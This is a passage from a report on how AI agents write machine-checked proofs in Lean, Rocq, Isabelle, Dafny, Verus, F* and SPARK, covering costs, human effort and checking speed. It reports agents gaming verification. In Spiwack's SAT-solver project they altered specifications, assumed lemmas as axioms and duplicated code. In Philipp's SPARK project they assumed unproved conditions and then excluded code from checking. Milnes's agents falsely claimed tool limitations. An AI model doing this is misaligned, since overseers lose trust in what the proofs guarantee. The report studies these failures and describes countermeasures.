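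Klaus and colleagues work at Runtime Verification, which used both tools on cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. The code supports virtual machines that run a program and produce a short proof that they ran it correctly. The team lists eight targets from two open-source projects, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. For one target, the team lists only the translation into Lean as a result.

The documented AI contribution is two theorems, which Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved in February 2026. Both concern a function that decides how far one round of a protocol may shrink its data. The function returns the smallest of several limits, and each theorem states that the result doesn't exceed one of them. Most of the work was unwrapping the failure cases that Hax adds to each subtraction. The rest was applying the fact that the smaller of two numbers is no larger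 than either. When Klaus and colleagues wrote in May, four other theorems about the function still had a `sorry` in place of a proof.

The team reports that AI provers handled this kind of structural reasoning and simple arithmetic well. People still had to prove harder algebraic identities, choose axioms for outside code and find loop invariants. The finding about invariants may already be out of date, because in the VeriContest test five months later, Opus 5.5 proved every theorem about Rust programs translated by a modified Aeneas. However, those programs were competition solutions, not cryptographic libraries.

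The team also had to change code to suit the translation tools. Aeneas could not process some generic functions, parallel iterators or calls to outside libraries. For one central calculation, the team therefore wrote a simpler version of the production function that uses only 64-bit integers. They proved that it matches the mathematical definition and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. They describe it as equivalent to the production code but report no proof of that, so buyers told that a Lean proof covers production Rust have reason to ask whether the tool translated the shipped source or a rewritten copy.

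Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, seems to avoid this problem. According to the Lean team's talk, the proofs cover the Rust code as engineers wrote it and stay current as they add processor-specific optimisations. The talk quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt and co-created Aeneas: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The talk gives no line counts, hours or costs to support this, and it doesn't attribute any of the proofs to AI. SymCrypt therefore shows that the Rust-to-Lean route can work on an important library, but not how much labour AI saves there.

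### Searching for seL4 proofs in Isabelle

The largest test on systems code uses theorems from seL4, the microkernel whose original proof took years of expert labour. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026, researchers trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on the individual steps of about 26,000 existing seL4 proofs. They then used it to search for new proofs:

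1. The system picks up to five promising goals, and the model suggests 128 possible next steps for each.
2. Isabelle tries every step. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If the tactic doesn't fit the goal, it tries other common tactics with the same lemmas.
3. Automatic tools look for counterexamples and discard any goal that turns out to be false, along with duplicates.
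4. The system ranks the remaining goals by the probability the model gave to the steps that led to them, and continues from the best.
5. If the search fails, it passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that asks automatic solvers for help.

The paper's signed overflow example shows why filtering matters. The model generated 8,445 candidate steps for that one theorem. About 44% of them led to duplicate goals, and more than half of the remaining goals were false.

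The system proved 77.6% of the theorems. FVEL, an earlier system that trained a model of the same size to write whole proofs at once, proved 7.8%, and Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The newer system's success rate fell to about 70% on theorems from parts of seL4 absent from the training data. The researchers also reported 2,167 theorems proved and 692 unsolved, which gives a slightly lower overall rate of about 76%.

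The share of theorems a system proves overstates the labour it saves, because short proofs are easier to find. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved, of all lengths, account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs.

The researchers also report a 79.8% saving in expert effort, but they estimated it in a simulation, giving the system the first part of a human proof and counting the rest as saved if it could finish. Theorems that needed no human lines contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points, so the figure mostly repeats the success rate and counts a one-line proof as much as a long one. The 36.2% is a better guide to how much proof writing the system saved.

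More than half of the successful proofs took under ten minutes, but the average was 139 minutes on a server with six high-end graphics processors. A version that used commercial models through an API cost about $4.10 per theorem and proved fewer of them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 could not complete even a three-step seL4 proof, but the researchers did not test coding agents that can run Isabelle and search its libraries freely, which they list as future work. Agents built on newer models solved almost all of the Lean project tasks in VeriSoftBench, so they may also exceed 77.6% on seL4.

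### A SAT solver in Rocq

Spiwack (2026) gives a more doubtful account in *Are we formal proofs yet?*. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proofs and used to head research at the consultancy Tweag, wanted to write only specifications and let a coding agent produce almost all of the code and proofs. He chose a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. He found using the agent considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but thinks he would have finished sooner by writing only the program.

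Specifications took much of the time. The solver has a simple specification, but proving it required an invariant of about 50 lines. Spiwack left out parts of the invariant, and the agent spent a long time attempting impossible proofs before he corrected it. The input parser and command-line interface had no useful specification.

Spiwack also had to read the code carefully, because the agent took shortcuts. It changed algorithms to make proofs easier, altered his specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. A fixed theorem and a check on axioms would catch some of these shortcuts, but not a slow algorithm that meets its specification. He ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he did not understand, so when a proof took too long he could not tell why.

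The agent usually exhausted his weekly token allowance in less than two days. He guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. Cheap models have since done better on narrower work. GPT-6 Luna proved most of the VeriContest theorems, but the specification and code were already finished.

Spiwack did not time a manual version, so both of his comparisons are an expert's impressions. If they are right, a company that already needs a proof would save labour by using an agent, but one that would otherwise ship tested but unproved code would take on extra work and have to justify it by the bugs the proof prevents.

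### How the projects compare

A dash means that the published account gives no figure.

| Project | Model | Size | Time and cost | Work left to people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib, Lean | Claude | — | — | Minimal guidance | — |
| Zstandard table builder, Lean | Several | One main theorem | 20 minutes, part of a $20 monthly plan | Original code, choice of theorem | — |
| Move borrow checker, Lean | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 39,000 lines | 27 working days | New proof strategies | 5–6 months (estimate) |
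| CertiRocq, Rocq | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7,800 lines | About 96 hours | Minimal involvement | Several months (a comparable proof) |
| lf-lean, Rocq to Lean | Several | 25,000 lines of Lean, 215,000 of Rocq proof | — | Six statements in 15 hours, plus building the tools | 2.75 person-years (estimate) |
| Runtime Verification, Lean | Aleph | Two theorems by AI | — | Specifications, invariants, harder proofs | — |
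| SymCrypt, Lean | — | — | — | — | — |
| seL4 search, Isabelle | Trained 7B model | 2,167 theorems | 139 minutes per proof on average | Theorem statements, most long proofs | Saving simulated |
| SAT solver, Rocq | — | Over 7,000 lines of proof | A week's tokens in under two days | Specifications, code review | Slower by hand with a proof, faster without one (impression) |
| Fiducia, Rocq | Claude | About 1,000 lines in the last attempt | Four days | Proof unfinished | — |

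These projects are not a fair sample of what a buyer would experience. People are more likely to write about a proof that worked than about one they abandoned, and Fiducia is the only project here that ended without its main proof. Several accounts also come from organisations that develop Lean or sell verification. The programs are also unusually easy to specify. Published standards define the zlib and Zstandard formats, the original textbook defines a correct translation for lf-lean, and mathematics defines much of what cryptographic code should compute. Business software with changing requirements and no written specification would probably need far more human work. Before relying on any of these speed-ups, a buyer should try the method on a few of their own typical components and count the hours spent on specifications, review and failed proofs.

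## Projects in which AI wrote proofs for Dafny, Verus, F* and SPARK

AI has also made verification with solver-backed tools much cheaper. In 2026, agents produced collections of roughly 75,000 to 186,000 lines in F*, Verus, Dafny and SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada programming language. In the most fully documented project, the models cost about $5,500 and the developer worked more than 1,100 hours. If that project is typical, the choice between verification approaches depends less on what the proofs cost to generate than on how much human attention each approach needs.

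### Textbook algorithms in F* and Pulse

Pulse is a language inside F* for programs that use pointers, mutable memory and concurrency. Its proofs use separation logic, which lets a proof about one piece of memory ignore the rest. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 verified about 50 algorithms and data structures from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Swamy, who works at Microsoft Research, started with a one-line prompt asking the agent to pick algorithms from the book and prove them correct. It quickly produced about 10,000 lines. After about a month of occasional guidance, the collection had passed 100,000 lines, none of which Swamy wrote. He doesn't give the cost.

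Much of the guidance concerned specifications. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, the agent's first specification required little more than a distance of at most zero from the starting point to itself. A later one required that no computed distance exceed the true shortest distance, which a program could satisfy by returning all zeros. In another version, the agent added a needless loop that checked the finished answer and reported whether it passed. Other agents missed this mistake in several rounds of review, but Swamy found it.

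The final specification requires every distance to equal the value of a reference function. Separate lemmas prove that this value is the length of a real path and that no path is shorter. Swamy gave feedback on this one algorithm about a dozen times. By his rough count, the whole collection has 5,000 lines of specification for people to audit, and he calls their quality highly variable. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes a later effort to find and automatically fix the remaining gaps.

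The choice of logic also affected how hard the proofs were. In Low*, an older F* framework whose proofs had to reason about the entire memory at each step, a PhD student needed many months to verify a doubly linked list. Agents verified one fairly quickly in Pulse, but Swamy expects they would also struggle in Low*. Both frameworks belong to F*, so whether a kernel checks the proof does not explain the difference.

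### Larger programs in F*, and one estimate of time saved

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, part of the F* online book, reports two much larger programs. The first is a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer uses. Agents wrote all of its code and proofs, more than 100,000 lines, and the resulting C code can replace the garbage collector in OCaml 4.14.0. The second is an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. It also exceeds 100,000 lines and can exchange data with the widely used OpenSSL library. The F* team does not report hours or costs for either program, but both show that agents using a solver-backed tool can produce working systems code as well as textbook algorithms.

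Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) estimate the time saved in *Proofs Promptly*. Their agents built verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The abstract doesn't name the proof assistant, but it was probably F* with Pulse, because Swamy credits his four co-authors on this paper in his account of the textbook project.

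Three experts completed the work in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that writing the proofs by hand would have taken about half a year. If they mean half a year of one person's time, the reduction in effort is about fourfold, from about 26 person-weeks to six, which would match the estimated speed-up for Sergey's borrow-checker proof in Lean. If they mean half a year for all three people, the reduction is about thirteenfold. The experts still described the problems, reviewed the specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant.

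### Parallel algorithms in Verus

*APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) reports a similar project in Rust. Milnes, a software engineer new to Verus, used Claude to verify the 121 algorithms in *Algorithms Parallel and Sequential*, another textbook. Of these, 81 have parallel versions. The result has 186,223 lines and took 1,123 hours of work over about 160 days. It still relies on some axioms, mainly about when two values of a generic type count as equal.

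Milnes values the programmer's time at $375,000 a year, which puts the total at about $245,000. The models cost about $5,500, or 2% of that. All these figures are self-reported. The hours include at least 30 days spent learning Verus and working around its limits, so an experienced user might need fewer.

For every 100 lines of executable code, the collection has about 48 lines of specification and 62 lines of proof. The seL4 proof has 2,300 lines of Isabelle for every 100 lines of C. Only part of this difference is due to the solver, because an operating-system kernel is much harder to verify than a textbook algorithm.

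The agents often claimed that Verus could not handle something, so Milnes had them test such claims with small experiments. Of 168 experiments, 107 succeeded. The agents also left many unnecessary assertions in their proofs. Milnes built a tool that removes each assertion in turn, reruns Verus and leaves out those Verus doesn't need. Removing one assertion saved 104 seconds of Z3 computing time.

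Milnes now considers specification review the main bottleneck, as Swamy does. By Milnes's count, a person has to read about a third of the verified code. Swamy's rough count for the F* collection was about 5%, but the two used different methods.

### The ten-step Dafny workflow

*Introduction to Algorithms* and Milnes's textbook cover mostly well-known methods. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, three researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology used Claude Code, with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, on 37 algorithms that include some much harder ones. The collection has 74,539 lines and 2,371 lemmas. The researchers developed a workflow with ten steps:

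1. Claude turns a published description of the algorithm into pseudocode and points out ambiguities.
2. Claude writes the preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews them with the pseudocode, and a tool then locks both.
3. Tools generate a Dafny version and a Python version.
4. Claude tests the Python version on random inputs.
5. Claude writes the loop invariants and the quantities that show each loop ends.
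6. A checker tests the invariants in Python, and Claude plans the lemmas.
7. Claude drafts the whole proof without running Dafny.
8. Subagents work on each proof obligation separately until Dafny accepts it.
9. Subagents reorganise the proof until Dafny accepts the entire file, and an audit looks for unproved assumptions.
10. The workflow saves the session records for later projects.

The lock in step 2 also covers every definition that the specification uses. Otherwise, a model could weaken the theorem without editing its text, for example by changing the definition of a path.

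Step 6 catches invariants that are true but useless for a proof. In the summing loop from the first Dafny example, the total s goes through 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, so it is never 4, but "s is not 4" can't serve as the invariant. The checker takes a state from a real run, such as i = 1 and s = 1, and changes it to one that still satisfies the invariant, such as i = 1 and s = 2. One more pass makes s equal to 4, so the loop does not preserve the invariant. Finding this in Python avoids a long search for a proof that doesn't exist. In seven cases where an obligation still failed after every attempt to make the solver faster, the checker showed that the statement was false.

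Of the 37 algorithms, 19 passed within a day of the researchers committing the pseudocode, while 13 took at least 30 days, including one that took 123. These are calendar days and include weeks when work stalled until the researchers built better diagnostic tools. Proof length was a poor predictor of the time taken. Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a network, has 3,285 lines and took one day. The person only chose the problem and watched progress, though a detailed Isabelle proof was available to draw on. A much simpler algorithm with 274 lines took 55 days, probably because the workflow was still immature.

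The largest completed proof has 9,731 lines and took 14 days. It verifies an algorithm that tests whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm. They did not report token counts or costs, or compare the workflow with verification by hand.

### Why the whole Dafny file has to verify

Steps 8 and 9 are separate because a Dafny file can fail even after every obligation in it has passed by itself. Step 8 sends each assertion to Z3 as a separate query, but by default Dafny groups several assertions into one query, which gives Z3 all the facts they involve. Many of these facts are about every point or every path in a network, so Z3 has to select particular points and paths to apply them to. When too many facts are visible, it can try so many irrelevant combinations that it runs out of time.

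The separate checks also depend on each other, because an obligation that calls a lemma assumes the lemma's conclusion. If a subagent changes that lemma to fix a different failure, the earlier result may no longer hold. Only a run of the verifier on the finished file shows that all the proofs still hold together.

The main routine for Lengauer–Tarjan, an algorithm used in compilers, had 36 timeouts at one point in this process. Hiding only some of the definitions from Z3 was not enough, so Claude hid most of them and moved the reasoning that needed them into separate lemmas. This eliminated the timeouts, reduced the number of obligations from 644 to 271, and cut Z3's workload by 93%.

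Checking assertions separately is sometimes a permanent solution, since Dafny lets an author request it for selected parts of a file. It reduced Z3's workload from 113 million units to 5 million for one algorithm, but made Z3 run out of memory on another until Claude hid some of the definitions. The researchers conclude that organising a proof for the solver was often harder than the mathematics. Lean proofs don't depend on Z3, though large goals can also slow down Lean's automation.

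### Security software in SPARK

SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, sends verification conditions to several SMT solvers, including Z3 and cvc5. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK, including cryptographic functions, secure network protocols and a messaging client. The software has 77,700 lines and 49,280 proved conditions. About a tenth of those conditions belong to a hash map that a person wrote.

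The large number of proved conditions is a poor measure of how much the proofs guarantee. For most of the software, including all the network protocols, the proofs rule out run-time errors such as overflow and reading outside an array, but do not show that the program computes the right result. The proofs for the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange do show this.

Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model charges. One of them, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, took about six hours to supervise, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is a fortyfold reduction in human time, or about twentyfold after counting the time spent on review and preparing instructions for the agent. Philipp presents this single comparison as illustrative.

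The FrodoKEM code contained an error that GNATprove could not catch. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme, and standard test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In another module, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving the keys for an SSH connection. Every condition passed and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed in a test against OpenSSH. No specification covered either property, so a kernel would have accepted the same code.

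The agent also tried to avoid difficult proofs. At first it told GNATprove to assume the conditions it could not prove. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from verification. Philipp could not ban exclusions altogether because code that uses network sockets needs them.

### The solver-backed projects compared

A dash again marks a missing figure.

| Project | Model | Size | Time and cost | Work left to people | Without AI |
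|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook algorithms, F* and Pulse | Claude Opus 4.6 | Over 100,000 lines | About a month | Repeated specification review | — |
| *Proofs Promptly*, probably F* and Pulse | — | Thousands of lines | Three experts for two weeks | Problem descriptions, specification review, some invariants | About half a year (estimate) |
| OCaml garbage collector, F* and Pulse | — | Over 100,000 lines | — | — | — |
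| TLS 1.3, F* and Pulse | — | Over 100,000 lines | — | — | — |
| Textbook algorithms, Verus | Claude | 186,223 lines | 1,123 hours, about $5,500 for models | Direction, specification review | — |
| 37 algorithms, Dafny | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 74,539 lines | 1 to 123 calendar days each | Specification review, changes of strategy | — |
| Security software, SPARK | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 77,700 lines | 16 hours and €150 for three modules | Direction, specification review | Six weeks for one module |

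Like the proof-assistant projects, these are mostly successes reported by the people who ran them. The F* team develops the tool it used, and many of the verified algorithms have well-known published proofs. The results suggest that models have made verification much cheaper both in proof assistants and in these tools, but the published savings are too rough to show which gained more.

### What the model writes and what the solver fills in

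In all these projects, the model supplies the ideas that a solver can't easily find, and the solver proves the routine consequences. For example, binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of the remaining range. The model has to supply the invariant that if the value is in the list, it lies in the remaining range. The solver then checks that this still holds in each case. If the middle element is too small, for instance, every earlier element is too, because the list is sorted, so the value can't be in the lower half. The solver also checks that the middle position lies within the list.

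If the solver can't finish a proof, the model has to add a hint, such as an intermediate assertion or a lemma. Proofs by induction often need one. For example, a proof that Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route has to cover paths of every length. According to *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of how experts write proofs in F* and Verus, F* users put much of the specification into the types of inputs and outputs, so code and proofs are closely mixed. As in Dafny, though, the solver still attempts the proof and the model adds hints where it fails.

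Solvers cannot prove some verification conditions even with hints. In the SPARK project, they failed to prove a fact about byte positions in one encryption scheme and an identity about rearranging bits in AES. The agent proved both in Isabelle, where it could work through the argument step by step.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes an agent that took about an hour to repair an old SPARK proof, with most of that time spent running the prover rather than the model. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and gives no exact breakdown of the time. If this pattern is common, developers wait longer for solver-backed proofs than the token bill suggests, but solver time is probably cheaper than the same amount of model time.

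### Whether the solver saves tokens and attempts

Using a solver instead of Lean may save few tokens. A solver spares the model from writing out routine steps, but a Lean proof can leave many of the same steps to `grind`. Extra work to organise a proof for Z3 could also offset some of the saving. In the Dafny project, agents spent many rounds hiding definitions and splitting up lemmas whose mathematics was already settled.

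No published test has measured how many tokens and attempts each route needs under matched conditions. The VeriContest comparison of Lean and Verus comes closest, but the model had more help in Lean.

For large, supervised projects, a difference in model spending may not matter much. If a Lean version of Milnes's collection needed the same number of human hours but five times the spending on models, the total would rise from about $245,000 to $267,000, or 9%. About 100 extra hours of human work would add the same amount. A buyer planning such a project should therefore first find out which route needs less supervision, but none of these projects measured that.

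Token costs matter more in a pipeline that verifies thousands of small functions without supervision. But the VeriContest proofs cost only a dollar or two each in either tool, so a solver that halved token use would save less than a dollar per function.

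## How long checking takes

A checker must verify every proof a model writes, and the time this takes adds to two terms in the cost formula. Each check during the search adds to c, the cost of an attempt, and each repeat of the check afterwards adds to R. Proof assistants used to be so slow on long programs that cheap proof writing alone would not have made them practical. In 2026 Lean's developers removed a major cause of the slowness, although most of the evidence for this comes from their own tests.

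### Tactics, kernel and solver

"Checking time" can mean the time taken by any of three processes. In Lean and Rocq, tactics first build a proof term, often trying lemmas that don't help, and the kernel then checks the finished term without searching. In Dafny, Verus and F*, the SMT solver's search also serves as the check.

| Cost | When it recurs | What a pipeline can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Running tactics | When the file or anything it imports changes | The stored proof term |
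| Kernel check | Together with the tactics, and whenever someone rechecks the stored term | The stored term, or the earlier verdict |
| SMT search | Whenever the verifier sends the condition to the solver again | Only the earlier verdict |

A build can skip all three if nothing has changed. If a buyer wants a fresh check rather than a saved verdict, a Lean user can run the kernel alone on the stored term, or run a second kernel on it. A Dafny user has to repeat the whole search.

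### Erbsen's challenge

To verify a program inside a proof assistant, the tactics usually go through it one command at a time and justify each step to the kernel. Boogie also goes through the program command by command, but it produces only formulas and no proof. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the resulting slowdown to a small test, which the Lean team's June 2026 talk presents. It uses the four-command language described earlier. The program reads an input into b, copies it to a, and then repeats a pair of assignments n times. For n = 1 it is:

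```
input b
a := b
a := a + a
a := a - b
skip
```

The theorem is that the program leaves memory unchanged, reads exactly one input and ends with that input in a. Doubling a and subtracting b always restores the original value, so the theorem holds for every n.

The proof applies one rule to each command:

| Command | What Lean has to establish | Record of variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `input b` | The rest works for every possible input v | b = v |
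| `a := b` | b has the value v | b = v, a = v |
| `a := a + a` | The new value is v + v | b = v, a = v, a = v + v |
| `a := a - b` | The new value is v | b = v, a = v, a = v + v, a = v |
| `skip` | The latest a equals the input, and memory is unchanged | Same as above |

Before each of the first four commands, another rule separates that command from the rest of the program. The total is nine rule applications for n = 1 and 4n + 5 in general, so the number of steps grows only linearly with the program's length.

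The problem is the size of each goal. It contains every command still to run and every update made so far, including old values of `a` that later updates have replaced. This always adds up to 2n + 2 parts, not counting the final `skip`. If each rule application has to go through the whole goal, the total work grows roughly with the square of n. For n = 10, 45 applications on goals with 22 parts require 990 visits to individual parts. For n = 1,000, the total is about 8 million visits, so a program 100 times longer needs about 8,000 times the work.

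This count is a simplification. The talk reports only that the time spent in MetaM, Lean's standard framework for writing tactics, is "superlinear", and gives no timings. Lean's documentation explains where the time goes. When a tactic applies a rule, it creates *metavariables*, placeholders for missing parts of the proof, such as the value of b in `a := b`. To fill one in, MetaM goes through the whole expression and checks that every variable in it is available at that point. Comparing two terms can also require unfolding definitions and other slow operations. If `grind` proves many similar conditions separately, it processes the same hypotheses each time.

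### Measurements in Rocq

The talk credits Adam Chlipala's group with documenting the problem in Rocq but names no paper. The closest published measurements are in *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* by Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), which Chlipala co-wrote. They studied rewriting (replacing part of an expression with something equal) rather than the generation of verification conditions, but many of the causes they found are the same.

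Their test case was Fiat Cryptography, which generates arithmetic code for cryptography and proves it correct. All major web browsers now include code it generated. The tool starts from a general template and rewrites it for one particular number format. The main measure of size is the number of *limbs*, the machine words needed to hold one large integer. The table compares two of Rocq's rewriting tactics, the second after a lot of manual tuning:

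| Limbs | `setoid_rewrite` | `rewrite_strat` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | Out of memory after 60 GB | 70 minutes |
| 5 | — | 11 hours (extrapolated) |
| 10 | — | 6,000 years (extrapolated) |

Curve25519, a widely used encryption standard, needs 5 limbs on a 64-bit machine and 10 on a 32-bit one, so these tactics failed at about the size where practical use begins. Lean at the time was somewhat faster than `setoid_rewrite` with one limb but had not finished two limbs after four hours.

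Gross and colleagues also timed the kernel separately, using a synthetic test with many nested variable definitions. The kernel took one second for about 250 definitions and, based on a fitted curve, would take 100 seconds for about 2,500. Building the proof took even longer as the test grew. A model that wrote proof terms directly, without tactics, would avoid the worst of the slowdown, but the kernel's checking time would still grow with the square of the program's size.

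The kernel's time grows this way because the proof term does. Suppose a proof turns f(f(x)) into g(g(x)) using the rule that f(x) equals g(x) for every x. The first step proves that f(f(x)) equals f(g(x)), and the second that f(g(x)) equals g(g(x)). Each step repeats the whole expression even though it changes only one part. With hundreds of steps on a long expression, most of the proof is repetition unless the proof assistant can store the repeated parts once.

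Gross and colleagues avoided the long record. They wrote a rewriting program in Rocq, proved it correct once, and had the kernel run it, a technique called *proof by reflection*. The proof term then only has to refer to the correctness theorem and the program's result. The new tool generated 32-bit code for P-521, their largest example, in under four minutes. By extrapolation, the old tactics would have taken longer than the age of the universe. But someone has to write and verify such a program for each kind of reasoning.

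### How SymM makes the tactics faster

Lean's repair is SymM, a framework for writing tools that go through programs step by step. Lean (2026) released it in February as part of version 4.28.0. It makes three main changes:

- **Cheaper rule application.** In SymM, a tactic can't remove a variable from a goal, so the list of available variables only grows. To check that an expression may fill a placeholder, Lean only has to look up the newest variable in that expression. SymM also compares terms mostly by their structure and skips type checks that could not reveal anything new.
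- **Shared terms.** Lean stores identical parts of expressions once. In Erbsen's challenge, successive goals can therefore share most of the remaining program and the record of variables.
- **Reused results.** `grind` carries what it has worked out about the hypotheses from one goal to the next. The simplifier also keeps results that don't depend on the current hypotheses, using what Lean's documentation calls a persistent cache.

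According to *sym interactive mode* (2026), a post on de Moura's website, this cache reduces the running time of a loop that alternates between simplifying and applying a rule from quadratic to linear. None of these changes adds to the trusted base.

The post reports that SymM processed more than 4,000 program steps in under a second on benchmarks Erbsen proposed, where "other systems can't handle 20". It doesn't name those systems. The June talk shows linear growth up to n = 1,000 for a version of the challenge written as imperative Lean code. The original challenge requires a foundational proof, and the talk reports no SymM result for it. A buyer who wants such proofs should test that case separately.

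### Velvet's timings against Dafny

The most direct comparison with a solver-backed tool is between Dafny and Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean. According to the June talk, Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny at first. After an intern at the Lean non-profit ported it to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three.

The Lean team labels these results preliminary. The talk doesn't give the individual times or specify whether they include the kernel check. The speed-up may not be due entirely to SymM, because the port may also have replaced the external solvers. In February, verse-lab's *Velvet* page on GitHub described automatic proofs using the external solvers cvc5 and Z3, while by July the *Velvet* package page described "SMT-inspired proof automation" inside Lean. Nobody outside the Lean team seems to have published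 timings of the new version. Dafny would have no general speed advantage on small programs if the results hold up, but a buyer should not rely on the results yet.

Timings from a different group support a narrower claim, that program proofs in Lean can scale well. Iris is a framework for proving programs correct with separation logic, originally written in Rocq. De Medeiros, Stepanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Iris in Lean*, compared the original with their Lean version on a program that makes a series of function calls and builds a list:

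| Program size | Lean | Rocq | Rocq time ÷ Lean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.086 seconds | 0.279 seconds | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.06 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 10.6 |

Lean's time rose 12-fold and Rocq's 40-fold when the program became ten times longer. De Medeiros and colleagues guess that Lean's kernel is better at sharing repeated terms and reusing the results of earlier type checks, which would address the repetition that Gross and colleagues found. They describe the benchmarks as synthetic. The test compares only two proof assistants, so it doesn't show how either would perform against Z3.

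### Build times and memory in a large project

A large AI-written proof can still take a lot of computing time to check. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine for which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote almost all of the code and Lean proofs. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs. The proofs show that, on two kinds of processor, neither the engine nor the code it produces can corrupt memory. The proofs are about 485,000 lines long, and the engine has fewer than 6,500 lines of C.

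Build time was "a constant concern" in the project. A build had more than 1,400 separate jobs, and some of its parts were slow:

| Part of the build | Time |
|---|---|
| Compiling the formal model of the RISC-V processor | About 45 CPU-minutes |
| Each lemma about a floating-point instruction | About 5 minutes |
| Stepping through a function's machine code | 5 to 25 seconds per cycle in its control flow |
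| Checking that the proof refers to the right executable file | About 80 seconds |
| The slowest single proofs | Tens of CPU-minutes |

The kernel isn't always the fast part. In the last check in the executable-file row, as in proof by reflection, the proof term is short but the kernel has to do the calculation.

Lean rebuilds only the modules affected by a change, so the developers tried to limit how many proofs each edit affected. The C compiler normally merges and rearranges functions, so a small edit to one could alter the machine code of several others and force Lean to recheck their proofs. The developers set the compiler not to merge the functions that generate machine code, and most edits then affected only one function's proof. The agents also split up modules and replaced slow tactics, often at the researcher's request. Even the project's 128-core machine hit a limit on open files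 when several agents built at once.

A checker can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Langley warns on ImperialViolet that a sufficiently complicated proof can make a type checker use vast amounts of memory. In his limited tests, models avoided this when writing their own proofs. But the LNSym example that exceeded his computer's memory was only a small function that counts the 1s in a binary number. Its proof used `bv_decide`, which calls a SAT solver and checks the certificate the solver returns. Memory also limits how many checks a pipeline can run in parallel, so a proof that needs 60 GB may occupy a machine that could otherwise check dozens of smaller ones.

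### What slow checking does to a model's search

A person writing a proof may check it a few dozen times, but a model that tests each tactic as it goes may check it hundreds of times. The search for seL4 proofs tried up to 128 candidate steps for a single goal.

The Iris timings show roughly how much this matters. Suppose a model needs 300 calls to the checker to prove a program of size 100, and each call reruns the proof from the start. Suppose also that each of the model's turns takes about 9 seconds, the average in the SafeJIT project, where the models spent 196 hours on about 79,500 requests.

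| | 1.06 seconds per check | 11.2 seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 checks | 5 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 300 model requests | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Total for one proof | 50 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Proofs per day, one at a time | 28 | 14 |

The slower checker halves the number of proofs per day. If the program were ten times longer and both checking times kept growing at the measured rates, the 300 checks would take about 65 minutes with the faster checker and 37 hours with the slower one. The growth rate of checking time therefore matters more to a buyer than the checking time on a small example.

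The computing bill would still be modest. At an assumed price of 5 cents per hour for a processor core, 56 minutes of checking costs about 5 cents, compared with $1.78 in model charges for the average VeriContest problem. Even the 37 hours would cost less than $2. Waiting is a bigger problem, as are proofs that the pipeline never finds because it stops the checker too early. These missed proofs lower p in the cost formula. With a one-minute limit per check, for example, the faster Rocq tactic in the Fiat Cryptography test would succeed with one limb and fail with more, even though the proofs exist.

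Developers of AI provers now design with the checker's speed in mind. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents Amazon's EasyProver, which tries several tactics in parallel and runs Lean on a service that adds capacity as needed. EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 Verina tasks and 597 of 600 NTP4VC conditions, though these scores don't show how much the faster checking contributed. *Sal* (2026), a Lean tool for verifying data that several computers update independently, limits its automatic tactics and leaves out one called `aesop` because of "prohibitively high verification times".

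Parallel checking helps when a model generates several attempts at the same goal. It helps less when each step depends on the result of the one before, so long proofs still need each check to be fast. Individual checks can also be slow in solver-backed tools. Z3 may run until its time limit on a condition it can't prove, so failed attempts can take longer than successful ones.

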